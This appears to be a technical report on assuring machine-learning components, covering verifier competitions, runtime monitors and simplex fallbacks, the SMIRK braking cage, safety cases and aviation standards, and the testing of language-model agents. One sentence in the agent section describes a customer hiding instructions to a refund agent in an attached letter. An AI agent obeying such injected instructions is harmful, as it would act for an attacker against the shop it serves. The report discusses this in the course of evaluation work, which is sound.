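The 2026 organisers recorded 1,135 incorrect results or missing counterexamples on the regular benchmarks. Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955 of them, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and five other tools had 28 between them, including one from α,β-CROWN. The published count doesn't separate false proofs, the dangerous kind of error, from faulty counterexamples.

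The competition may also miss some false proofs. When a tool claims a proof, the organisers can refute it only if someone finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples many inputs and searches near the extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it reports the property as proved, although its developer calls these answers unsound. The competition counted 204 of them as correct, and they may all be true, but SobolBox did not prove them.

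ACT's result on the vision transformers raises a similar doubt. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The higher score could come from a better method or from a bug. The benchmark's designers had already removed images for which a standard search finds a counterexample, and they warn that this version may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT came tenth overall and gave ten incorrect results elsewhere.

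Researchers have begun to test verifiers on problems with known answers. Some of these problems are networks built from logic puzzles, half of which have a solution. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find, and it exposed eight errors in NeuralSAT and one in α,β-CROWN. Such tests can reveal bugs but can't show that none are left.

A more thorough remedy is to make the verifier write out its proof for a separate program to check. For the two-neuron example, the proof would consist of the three final cases and the bound for each. Checking these is much simpler than finding them, so the checker can be short enough for people to inspect closely. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. The proofs would be particularly valuable for a tool like Vibecheck, because engineers could rely on its results without trusting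 AI-written code.

### How far the methods have reached practice

Newcomb and Ochoa searched four digital libraries for studies that applied formal methods to machine learning in safety-critical settings. They selected 46 of the 916 search results, which covered 2020 to mid-2025. They define formal methods broadly, including checks during operation as well as proofs in advance. Controllers were the most common application, with 11 studies, followed by components trained by trial and error and perception networks, with five each.

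Several of the studies examine systems close to real products, especially in aviation. One verifies a Collins Aerospace network that estimates the life of a part. Another study, of a controller for avoiding vertical collisions, divides the possible situations into small cells and identifies those where the network's command is provably safe and those where it might not be. Engineers could use the results to decide where another system should take over.

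Most of the work, however, remains far from practical use. The networks were small or medium-sized, and many evaluations used narrow benchmarks without a trial in real conditions. Nearly all the studies verified a network only after training and did not use the results to improve it. Newcomb and Ochoa also note that the methods require expertise and integrate poorly with the software that machine-learning teams normally use. Only seven of the 46 studies explicitly discussed their own limitations, so the published results may well make the methods look more mature than they are.

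The review can't show how much companies use these methods privately, because it covered only published research and excluded company reports. Its search terms also required words such as "safety-critical", which a paper on image classification might not contain. But a manufacturer that relied on such a proof for certification would have good reason to publicise it, and the gaps that Newcomb and Ochoa describe match those in the two competitions. For now, proof is most useful for small networks with a few numerical inputs, where engineers can say in physical terms what the output should be.

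## Monitors and fallbacks during operation

When engineers can't prove that a learned component is correct, they can put a simple guard around it and verify the guard instead. The guard monitors the system while it runs and overrides the component before the system becomes unsafe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the guard is usually easier to verify because it only has to keep the system safe, while the component also has to perform well. The guard gets no harder to verify as the component grows more complex, and engineers needn't verify it again when the component changes. This helps teams that retrain their networks often, although a guard that is itself trained on data loses much of this advantage.

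The guard can also override a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fainted during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS, which was designed without any need to verify the pilot's behaviour, calculated that a crash was imminent, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

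### The simplex architecture

Engineers developed the best-known design of this kind, the simplex architecture, in the 1990s. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, apply it to neural networks. It works as follows:

1. The learned component proposes a command, such as a steering angle.
2. A monitor checks whether the system is still in a state from which the fallback could keep it safe.
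3. If it is, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If not, the monitor disconnects the learned component, and the fallback, a simple controller that engineers have verified by conventional methods, takes over.
5. When the danger has passed, the monitor gives control back to the learned component.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) report in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the original design, the fallback kept control for good once it took over. Their version returns control to the network and also retrains the network after it proposes something unsafe. If the monitor returns control too readily, the system may switch back and forth rapidly, which wears out machinery and can make the system unstable. Engineers can prevent this by requiring a larger safety margin for returning control to the network than for letting the network keep it.

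"Safety cage" is a looser term. It also covers guards that merely reject a component's output and leave the driver in charge.

The monitor and fallback also have to keep working when the learned component's software crashes. Nesti and colleagues therefore divide one chip into two isolated parts. The network runs under Linux in one, and the monitor and fallback run in the other, so a late answer or a cyberattack on the Linux side can't disable them. They tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and the fallback handled unsafe behaviour by the network in both.

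### Switching in time

A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not yet hit anything, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, but it can no longer stop. The monitor therefore has to switch while the fallback can still succeed. If v is the car's speed, a its braking deceleration and d the distance to an obstacle, the car can stop in time only if

v² / 2a ≤ d.

The car needs 39 metres to stop from 25 metres per second at a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared. A monitor that checks ten times a second must also allow for the 2.5 metres the car travels between checks, so it must switch to the fallback at about 42 metres. A much larger margin would cause needless braking.

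Engineers can verify this rule far more easily than a neural network, but the rule needs a value for the distance d. A radar can measure d independently of the animal detector. If the detector supplies d instead, the monitor is no more reliable than the component it is supposed to check, because it cannot react to a moose that the detector misses.

Some guards adjust commands instead of switching. They output the safe command u closest to the proposed one, minimising |u − u_proposed|. If the network outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², but safety requires braking at 0.5 m/s² or more, the guard brakes at exactly 0.5 m/s². Adjusting the command is smoother than full braking but generally takes more computing power.

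### Three kinds of monitor

| Kind of monitor | Example for the animal detector | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Range and plausibility check | Reject an "animal" ten metres tall | Accepts plausible errors, such as an empty road |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Raise an alarm if an image differs too much from the training images | The network may handle unfamiliar images well and familiar ones badly |
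| Formal rule | Brake if the car could reach an obstacle within two seconds | Relies on correct positions and equations of motion |

Plausibility checks are the easiest to write and verify. They can also check that data is arriving, for example by raising an alarm when a sensor stops sending its regular signal.

A common detector of unfamiliar inputs is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into far fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Engineers train it on the same images as the main component, so it should reconstruct similar images well and others badly. The monitor calculates the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels and raises an alarm if this exceeds a threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) stresses that monitoring should also cover the sensors, data flow, and the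 model's response time and outputs.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor that checks a formal rule by calculating every position a car could soon reach. The monitor switches to a safety controller if any of these positions overlaps with an obstacle or with the possible positions of another vehicle. Tools that prove controllers safe in advance make similar calculations, but they must cover every starting state, whereas the monitor starts from the car's current one. Even so, Nesti and colleagues warn that the calculation may be too demanding for small onboard computers. They used a simpler set of limits for their rover.

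### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector fails on one frame in 1,000. A monitor catches 95% of these failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of good frames. In a million frames, this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector fails | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Detector works | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

The monitor reduces undetected failures from 1,000 to 50 per million frames, but 9,990 of its 10,940 alarms (91%) are false. With a camera that takes ten frames a second, it would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds on average. Engineers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1% to below 0.1% for even half the alarms to be genuine.

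A car can't brake hard every ten seconds, so the fallback has to be mild, such as slowing slightly, or the monitor has to wait for several alarms in a row, which delays the response. Drivers and pilots may also lose patience with false alarms. In a study of Auto GCAS that Hobbs and colleagues cite, one pilot said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

### When fog affects both

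The figure of 5 in 100,000 comes from multiplying two probabilities:

P(undetected failure) = P(detector fails) · P(monitor misses it, given that the detector fails).

The second probability has to reflect the detector's real failures in the conditions where they occur. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 failures happen in fog, and that the monitor uses the same camera as the detector. The monitor still catches 95% of the other 800 failures, but only 10% of those in fog. It then misses 180 failures in fog and 40 elsewhere. The total of 220 is equivalent to 22 in 100,000 frames, more than four times as many as before.

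The effect in fog is worse than this average suggests. If 2% of the frames are foggy, the detector fails on 1% of those frames, and the monitor lowers that to only 0.9%. A team that had tested the monitor only in clear weather would not know this.

A separate check for fog helps only if it works when the detector fails. The National Academies caution that a learned check of whether a car is within its operational design domain will also make errors. As with redundant detectors, it helps if the check uses a different sensor, such as radar.

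### Experiments on monitors

Recent results for learned monitors are far worse than the invented figures above. *TRIM* (2026) tests monitors for a network that locates objects in three dimensions. They look for signs of error in the network's internal activity over several frames. The best version performed as follows:

| Share of errors caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
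| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

A monitor that raised alarms at random would have a false-alarm rate of 95% when catching 95% of errors, so this monitor does better than chance. But it would be impractical for triggering a fallback, because the car would be in fallback mode most of the time. No version was much better than chance at catching 99% of errors. Using eight frames instead of one slightly lowered the false-alarm rate when catching 95% of errors, from 83% to 77% in one comparison.

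Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance with a score that covers all possible thresholds. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for learned controllers, also reports false alarms at 95% detection, because a monitor in use has only one threshold. The best monitor was the same on both measures for eight of nine kinds of anomaly, but differed for the ninth. A team that relied on the overall score could therefore choose the wrong monitor.

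The delay before an alarm also matters, because a car at 25 metres per second travels 12.5 metres in half a second. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) presents a monitor for networks that predict where other road users will move. The monitor compares each prediction with what then happens and raises an alarm when the pattern of errors changes. Stricter control of false alarms generally makes detection slower. The method also works only where the true outcome is known soon after the prediction.

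Results are hard to compare across studies. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, note that developers mostly test a monitor on one chosen scenario with one measure, and they propose a common framework with four datasets and seven measures. Even in a common test, engineers can include only unfamiliar objects they already know about, and they can't check before deployment whether these resemble the ones the system will meet. The National Academies explain that networks learn only the features their training requires, so they may not register that an object is new in some other respect. If every animal in the training images stood on the ground, for example, a monitor might not flag a kangaroo in mid-hop as unfamiliar.

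### The SMIRK safety cage

Participants in the 2017 Swedish workshops favoured a safety cage, and researchers built one in a later stage of the same project. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. It operates on rural roads in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

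A radar first detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then examines the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules checks whether the detection is plausible, for example by rejecting pedestrians that appear to fly. The car brakes only if the combined evidence is strong enough.

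This cage protects against needless braking. It can't catch a missed pedestrian, because it examines an image only after the network has reported a pedestrian in it. The team prioritized preventing needless braking because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses but has no chance to counteract sudden braking. In an earlier design, SMIRK would have prompted the driver to take over when an image looked unfamiliar.

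Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on images they had kept separate for the purpose.

| Result | Requirement | Network alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 metres, per image | At most 0.1% | 0.21% (330) | 0.015% (23) |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% (165) | 3.2% (2,927) |

SMIRK met both requirements only with the autoencoder, which rejected all the cubes and pyramids that served as false pedestrians. But the autoencoder increased the number of missed pedestrians at close range almost eighteenfold.

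Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 involved male pedestrians, and the only adult man in these images was a construction worker. The training images had shown two men, one in casual clothes and one in business clothes. Without the autoencoder, the network had missed the construction worker in just 54 of about 69,000 images. The autoencoder evidently rejected this real pedestrian because he looked different from those in the training data.

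Such a mistake could be serious in SMIRK because once the cage has classified an object as an anomaly, later images can't change that. Yet tests of the complete system did not reveal a problem. SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, four of which featured the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. SMIRK also ignored the geometric shapes in all 13 scenarios that contained one.

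The team also found that one monitor could not cover every kind of unfamiliar input. When applied to the whole image, the autoencoder showed promise in detecting nightfall or heavy fog but could not pick out odd objects, which were too small to affect the average much. The final version checks only the area around the supposed pedestrian and is switched off for objects closer than ten metres, where its results were unreliable. The simulator contained little besides pedestrians and simple shapes, so the low number of false detections is weak evidence about real roads, which have signposts, shadows and animals.

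### Systems that cannot stop

One objection to all these designs is that some systems have no safe fallback. An aeroplane, for example, cannot stop in the air without falling, whereas a car can often slow down and stop.

Hobbs and colleagues answer that a fallback only has to bring the system into a pattern of movement it can safely continue, rather than to a stop. An aeroplane can fly in circles through clear airspace, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that keeps it away from others. Engineers can verify such a pattern in advance, and the monitor then only has to check that the system can still reach it. An aeroplane can circle only until its fuel runs out, but this gives a pilot or ground crew time to find another solution.

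The F-16's fallback is simpler still: the aircraft rolls until its wings are level, then pulls up. Other systems choose from several manoeuvres, including one for avoiding mid-air collisions that has nine. A monitor can wait to intervene until only one of the manoeuvres would still work, which minimises needless interventions.

Auto GCAS does not intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, because a sudden pull-up in these situations could cause an accident. When the system does not intervene, safety depends on the pilot, or on the learned component if there is no pilot.

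A fallback can also finish the task less well. For example, an aircraft that lands by camera could switch to a radio landing system if the airport has one. But many learned components, including the animal detector, have no conventional version to switch to. Hobbs and colleagues accept that even with a guard, engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. They also advise against adding a guard where a simple controller would do, since every guard adds cost and more parts that can fail.

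## Safety arguments, standards and certification

Tests, proofs and monitors each support a limited statement about a learned component. Before a manufacturer or regulator allows the component into use, someone has to judge whether these statements together are enough. An assurance case sets out the reasons for that judgement in writing, and engineers call it a safety case if it concerns safety. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) follow common usage and define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

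Unlike a test report, a safety case has to explain why the results support the claim. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, follows this approach, and the National Academies cite it as a good example because it requires both evidence and reasoning for every safety claim.

### A short case for the animal detector

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its animal detector makes the car brake in time for large animals and rarely makes it brake without cause. The claim covers rural roads, at speeds up to 100 km/h and outside thick fog. The safety argument divides this claim into four sub-claims, all of which must be true. The evidence in this example is invented.

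| Part | Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The test images represent the stated roads and conditions | Number of images for each combination of animal, light and weather | All the images come from Sweden |
| Model | The network detects at least 99% of large animals within 80 metres | No misses in 300 independent scenes | The team retrained the network after the test |
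| System | The car brakes in time, with at most one false alarm per 1,000 km | Runs with a moose dummy, and 3,000 km without a false alarm | The dummy never leaps out of a ditch |
| Operation | The car notices when it leaves the stated conditions | Tests of the monitor in fog | The monitor uses the same camera as the detector |

If engineers express their confidence in each sub-claim as a probability pᵢ, the probability that all of them are true lies within these limits:

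1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest pᵢ.

Suppose the engineers are 95% confident in each of the claims about the model, system and operation, but only 60% confident in the claim about the data because the car will also be sold in Australia. Their confidence in the whole case should then be between 45% and 60%. Testing another thousand Swedish scenes would strengthen the claim about the model but could not raise the 60% upper limit. Collecting Australian images, such as images of kangaroos, would help more because it could increase confidence in the data.

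The formula covers only the sub-claims that someone thought to include. This case doesn't mention drivers who stop watching the road because they trust the detector, so it could be sound in all four parts and still leave out a serious hazard.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, published by researchers at the University of York in 2021, is a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component while the component is being developed. At the end of each of its six stages, the team fills in a template for one part of the argument. If the team finds a problem at any stage, it may have to return to an earlier one.

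1. **Scope.** The team starts from the safety requirements for the whole system and decides which of them the learned component has to meet. If a radar can also detect obstacles, the camera component may have a lighter burden.
2. **Requirements.** The team turns these into measurable requirements for the model, covering both performance and robustness. In York's pedestrian example, "identify pedestrians in their correct position" becomes a rule that the box around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. Experts or simulations then check that a system meeting the new requirements would be safe.
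3. **Data.** The team specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be. It collects separate sets for development, for internal tests and for final verification.
4. **Learning.** Developers train several candidate models, choose one, and record why they chose it and how they set its thresholds.
5. **Verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers check every requirement at least once, by testing, by proof or by both. The developers never see the verification data, because they could otherwise adjust the model to those particular examples.
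6. **Deployment.** The team installs the model in the system, tests it in realistic scenarios, and sets up monitors for the assumptions behind the case. If the case assumes daylight, the car has to measure the light and respond when it gets dark.

Checks at the data stage can reveal gaps that an overall accuracy figure would hide. Hawkins and colleagues describe a recogniser for 43 kinds of road sign across seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of concealment, which gives 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might find no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. The team can leave gaps if it explains why they are acceptable. In a medical example, a model that predicts kidney failure was trained on data in which 93.6% of the patients were male, although hospitals would use it for both sexes.

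Hawkins and colleagues warn that a proof that a network is robust to small pixel changes is little evidence of how it will perform in rain. AMLAS therefore requires the team to justify how it translates each safety requirement into a formal property.

AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as given and assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct. Its templates include claims that the test environment resembles real operation and that the mathematical model used in a proof represents the real network, but it leaves users to develop the arguments for both. It focuses on models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use.

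Borg and colleagues applied the whole method to SMIRK, a simulated pedestrian-braking system, and believed they were the first to do so independently of the York researchers. They report that the safety case was large, with 34 pieces of documentation, even though SMIRK had to handle only one pedestrian at a time in clear daylight. They also found simulated training data particularly limited as a source of images without pedestrians. To choose between candidate models, they needed a formula that weighed different errors against each other, so the whole team had to agree on what mattered most.

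### Standards for cars and industrial equipment

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by a system's limitations. For example, an animal detector may miss a moose in poor light even though it is working as its developers built it. As Borg and colleagues describe the process, engineers first test the hazardous scenarios they know about, then search for unknown ones and add any they find to the known list. If the remaining risk is too high, they have to change the function, for example by restricting it to lower speeds. ISO 21448 does not cover deliberate attacks.

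ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on both standards to address AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, data, verification and monitoring in use, and it calls for an assurance argument that connects them. It does not set an acceptable number of missed animals. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue before its members reach the consensus needed for a full international standard.

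ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, deals with AI and functional safety across industries. It is a technical report, so it offers information rather than requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- in Class I, engineers can apply existing safety standards;
- in Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties a component needs and methods for achieving them;
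- in Class III, they cannot identify suitable methods either.

A neural network that detects animals would be in Class II at best. A team can use the report to recognise this but can't certify a product against it. A successor project, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements.

### Aviation's long road to a standard

Aviation has more detailed proposals, which partly grew out of earlier work by industry. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) brought together specialists from French aerospace, railway and car companies. Some of them also belonged to the committee drafting an aviation standard, and a reviewer from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commented on the text. The group named seven main challenges: probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, data quality, explainability, robustness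 and verifiability. It treated verifiability separately from specifiability, the difficulty of writing a specification.

The white paper also describes learning algorithms as "fundamentally stochastic". Chance plays a part in training, but once a model stops learning, its errors are systematic.

Aviation authorities treat hardware and software differently in certification. Hardware must stay within a maximum failure probability, while software must be developed with a prescribed level of rigor, on the view that its errors are design mistakes to be found and removed. Pai expects learned components to need both kinds of requirement.

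For the aircraft system that recognises "No Entry" signs, the safety assessment uses such a probability to set a limit for the neural network. Losing the warning is a minor failure, for which the rules allow a probability of one in 1,000 per flight hour. The assessment allows the learned component to miss a sign on four in 10,000 flights. An aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight, so the limit is two misses per 10,000 signs.

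Suppose the network misses the sign in 10% of images, and the system needs at least six detections in 12 images to confirm it. If the misses were independent, the system would overlook about five signs in 100,000, which is within the limit of 20 in 100,000. If a dirty sign caused all 12 images to fail, the system could overlook one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. The same network could therefore pass or fail depending on whether its misses are assumed to be independent. Pai found that the aviation guidance available in 2025 did not explain how to derive valid performance requirements from a safety objective, and proposed a method for doing so.

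EASA has been developing its guidance in stages. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that it expects evidence about a system's intended function, data, performance, human users and monitoring after release. The amount should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. EASA also warns that a human "in the loop" is not enough without a workable role, suitable training and a way to override the system.

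It distinguishes four levels of AI:

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information automatically, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, which cover Levels 1 and 2. EASA presents them as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not published its responses as of September. The specifications are general, and EASA plans a second proposal to adapt them to particular areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the second proposal was due in 2026.

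In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of the third issue of a separate concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. It is exploratory guidance, so a manufacturer can use it to prepare for discussions with the agency but not as a settled set of rules.

The joint standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also unfinished. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International set up its committee in 2019, and it has so far published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy. The draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. The committee's page (EUROCAE, *WG-114*) still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, examples of use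 and a study of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) says that the draft defines a development life cycle for machine-learning components. Such a life cycle gives manufacturers and authorities a common list of activities and evidence, but it can't ensure that a method exists for every item. A US report from June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such components confidently.

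### The National Academies' findings

The National Academies conclude that current machine-learning components "fall short of safety-critical standards" because ordinary training minimises the average error, so a network can do well overall but poorly on rare events. They want developers to redesign components to maintain a verified level of accuracy throughout the operational design domain.

Developers would set a separate accuracy target for each scenario, with stricter targets where errors do more harm. They could then train the network on increasing amounts of data, plot its accuracy, and estimate how much more data each target requires. For the animal detector, this might mean collecting thousands more images of moose at dusk but few more of empty roads at noon. The separate verification team would check each scenario and replace image backgrounds to make sure the network had not learned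 to recognise snow instead of animals.

The National Academies accept that some errors will remain, so they want each component to give a reliable estimate of its own uncertainty that the rest of the system can respond to. At night, for example, a car that can't identify an object ahead could turn up its headlights. Developers also need to keep collecting data on new kinds of object and retraining the network. This makes a safety case harder to maintain, because earlier evidence may no longer apply after each retraining. AMLAS requires teams to repeat its deployment stage for every update.

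Any safety case still contains unproved assumptions before release, such as the assumption that the unfamiliar objects used to test a monitor resemble those it will encounter in use. A safety case for the animal detector can only state this assumption and include a plan for what to do if it is wrong.

The committee also says that formal methods do not scale to large, deep networks and cover only narrow kinds of disturbance, so engineers have to rely on testing. This describes camera components well, although recent verifiers have proved a few narrow properties of networks with over 100 million weights. The general conclusion that learned components fall short is less convincing for small networks with a few numerical inputs, because formal proof works much better on them.

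### Does a structured argument help or mislead?

Supporters of assurance cases argue that such cases are the only workable way to combine partial evidence. No test result covers every road, no proof covers every kind of animal, and no accuracy figure accounts for the car's brakes. Borg and colleagues cite Willers and colleagues, who stress that accuracy metrics alone cannot determine safety. A fixed checklist also needs an argument, because its use rests on the assumption that a component that passes every item is safe enough. Decades of experience support that assumption for conventional aviation software, but not yet for neural networks. A written case at least exposes such assumptions to criticism.

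Critics reply that the developer usually writes the safety case and wants it to succeed, so a long document can make weak evidence look conclusive. The best-known example is the loss of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people preparing it had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A machine-learning team could easily make the same assumption about a detector that has been used over millions of kilometres without incident.

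Research on reviewing gives critics of safety cases some support. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined real safety arguments and found recurring errors of reasoning. Flawed arguments therefore get into finished documents, and careful readers can find some of the flaws. The study did not measure what share reviewers normally miss, which would require giving them arguments with planted errors. Tan cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether or not they were correct. Safety cases may persuade reviewers in the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

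SMIRK met its overall limit for missed pedestrians, so that step of the safety argument succeeded, even though the system's safety cage had rejected thousands of images of people, mostly of a single construction worker. A reviewer who checked only that limit would have accepted the result. But the team published the system, the safety case and detailed results, so outsiders can find the weakness and object to it.

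One safeguard is to decide what evidence will count before seeing the results. Tan did this in a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, in which AI wrote the program for the geometry and conventional software calculated the stresses. The stresses looked favourable, but Tan had required evidence that they would stay almost the same if the software divided the part into smaller pieces. That evidence was insufficient, so the stress criteria did not pass and an engineer had to judge them. The study had a single author and covered one example, but the rule could also stop a team from lowering the animal detector's target after a disappointing test.

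Bloomfield and Rushby, whose work Tan describes, suggest changing the system when the evidence for a component is weak. A well-verified guard or a second, different component can compensate. If neither is available, the manufacturer can make a smaller claim. An animal detector that only warns the driver needs much less evidence than one the car relies on to brake. The manufacturer would still have to show that false warnings don't distract drivers and that drivers keep watching for animals themselves.

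## Checking language models and agents

The animal detector takes an image of fixed size and gives one of two answers, whereas a language model takes text of almost any length and returns more text. An agent may call a language model a hundred times before it finishes a task. For example, an agent that handles refund requests for an online shop might read the customer's message, look up the order, compare it with the shop's policy, issue or refuse a refund, and write a reply.

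Engineers can't easily define a set of inputs for this agent. For images, they can take every image within a small distance of a photograph, but this works poorly for text because similar wording doesn't reliably mean similar content. "I have received the parcel" and "I have not received the parcel" differ by one word and call for opposite decisions, while two customers can report the same broken kettle in completely different sentences. The input also includes whatever the agent reads while it works, and a dishonest customer could hide instructions to the agent in an attached letter.

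Many different replies can be acceptable, so a tester can't just compare an agent's reply with a stored one. If the agent is handling a refund, for example, the amount has to be right, the explanation has to match the policy, and the tone has to be civil. Lu and colleagues add that companies' tasks contain unwritten constraints, and that the experts who judge the results change their standards over time. Whenever the supplier updates the language model, it is unclear how much of the evidence gathered before the update still applies.

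### How small error rates add up

If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real steps are rarely independent. Without that assumption, an agent with a 99% success rate per step could complete anywhere from 0% to 99% of its 100-step tasks, by the same formula as for the sub-claims of a safety case. It would complete 99% if all its errors fell in one task out of every hundred, perhaps because that customer's record is corrupt, and none if every task contained exactly one error. Teams therefore have to measure success on whole tasks.

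The formula also does not account for corrected errors. Suppose a check after each step catches nine errors in ten, and the agent then repeats the step correctly. The failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Checking only the final reply is less effective, because an agent that opens the wrong customer's order at the start can carry out every later step correctly and write a reply that fits the wrong order.

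### Expert review

The most flexible check is for an expert to read the output and accept, correct or reject it. Experts can apply standards that nobody has written down, which helps explain why so many agent teams rely on them. But their time is expensive, and they often disagree.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this disagreement among experienced AI safety researchers. The researchers scored research proposals from 1 to 5 alone, then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussion. Afterwards, it was 68% among judgements that the researchers held with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work and others arose because someone had misread the proposal, both of which a team with a single reviewer would miss.

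Reviewers may also trust the agent too much. Someone who has approved 200 correct refunds in a row may barely read the next one. Tan cites Parasuraman and Manzey, who reviewed the research and found that both novices and experts become complacent about automated systems, and that training alone does not prevent the resulting errors.

A team can estimate how often a reviewer catches an agent's mistakes by planting some. If the reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted mistakes, the 95% Wilson interval for the true catch rate runs from 70% to 97%. The team still has to guess which mistakes to plant, and the agent's real ones may be harder to spot.

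### Benchmark sets

A team can rerun its benchmark after every update, but small benchmarks can't detect small changes. Suppose the old version completes 80 of 100 tasks and the new one completes 85 of another 100. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 percentage points worse to 15 points better. Giving both versions the same tasks usually narrows this interval.

An average score can also hide inconsistency. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks may always succeed on 80% of them and always fail on the rest, or it may succeed 80% of the time on each task. If the team runs every task five times, the first agent succeeds all five times on 80% of the tasks and the second on about 33% (0.8⁵). A company could give the first agent only the tasks it handles well, but would have to check everything the second one does.

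Scores on one kind of work poorly predict scores on another. In the benchmark that Lu's team built from companies' real tasks, scores ranged from 62 out of 100 in technology research to 30 in human resources. The models date from early 2026, so newer ones would probably score higher, but a team would still need to test them on its own kind of work. Lu and colleagues cite an analysis by Wang and colleagues of 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks, which found that agent development concentrates heavily on programming and neglects occupations that employ far more people.

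Many benchmarks take their tasks from finished work, such as software bugs that programmers have already fixed. If the solutions were in a model's training data, a high score may partly reflect memorization.

### Model judges

A model judge receives the task, the agent's output and usually a list of points on which to award marks, and returns a score or verdict. It can grade thousands of replies overnight, but its mistakes distort the results. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good replies and 30% of bad ones. If a share p of an agent's replies is good, the judge passes

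0.95p + 0.30(1 − p)

of them. An agent that is right 80% of the time gets a pass rate of 82%, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 69%, so a gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to 13. A team that has measured the judge's error rates against experts' labels can solve the formula for p and recover the true shares. It has to measure them again when the agent changes, because a new version may make mistakes that the judge is worse at spotting.

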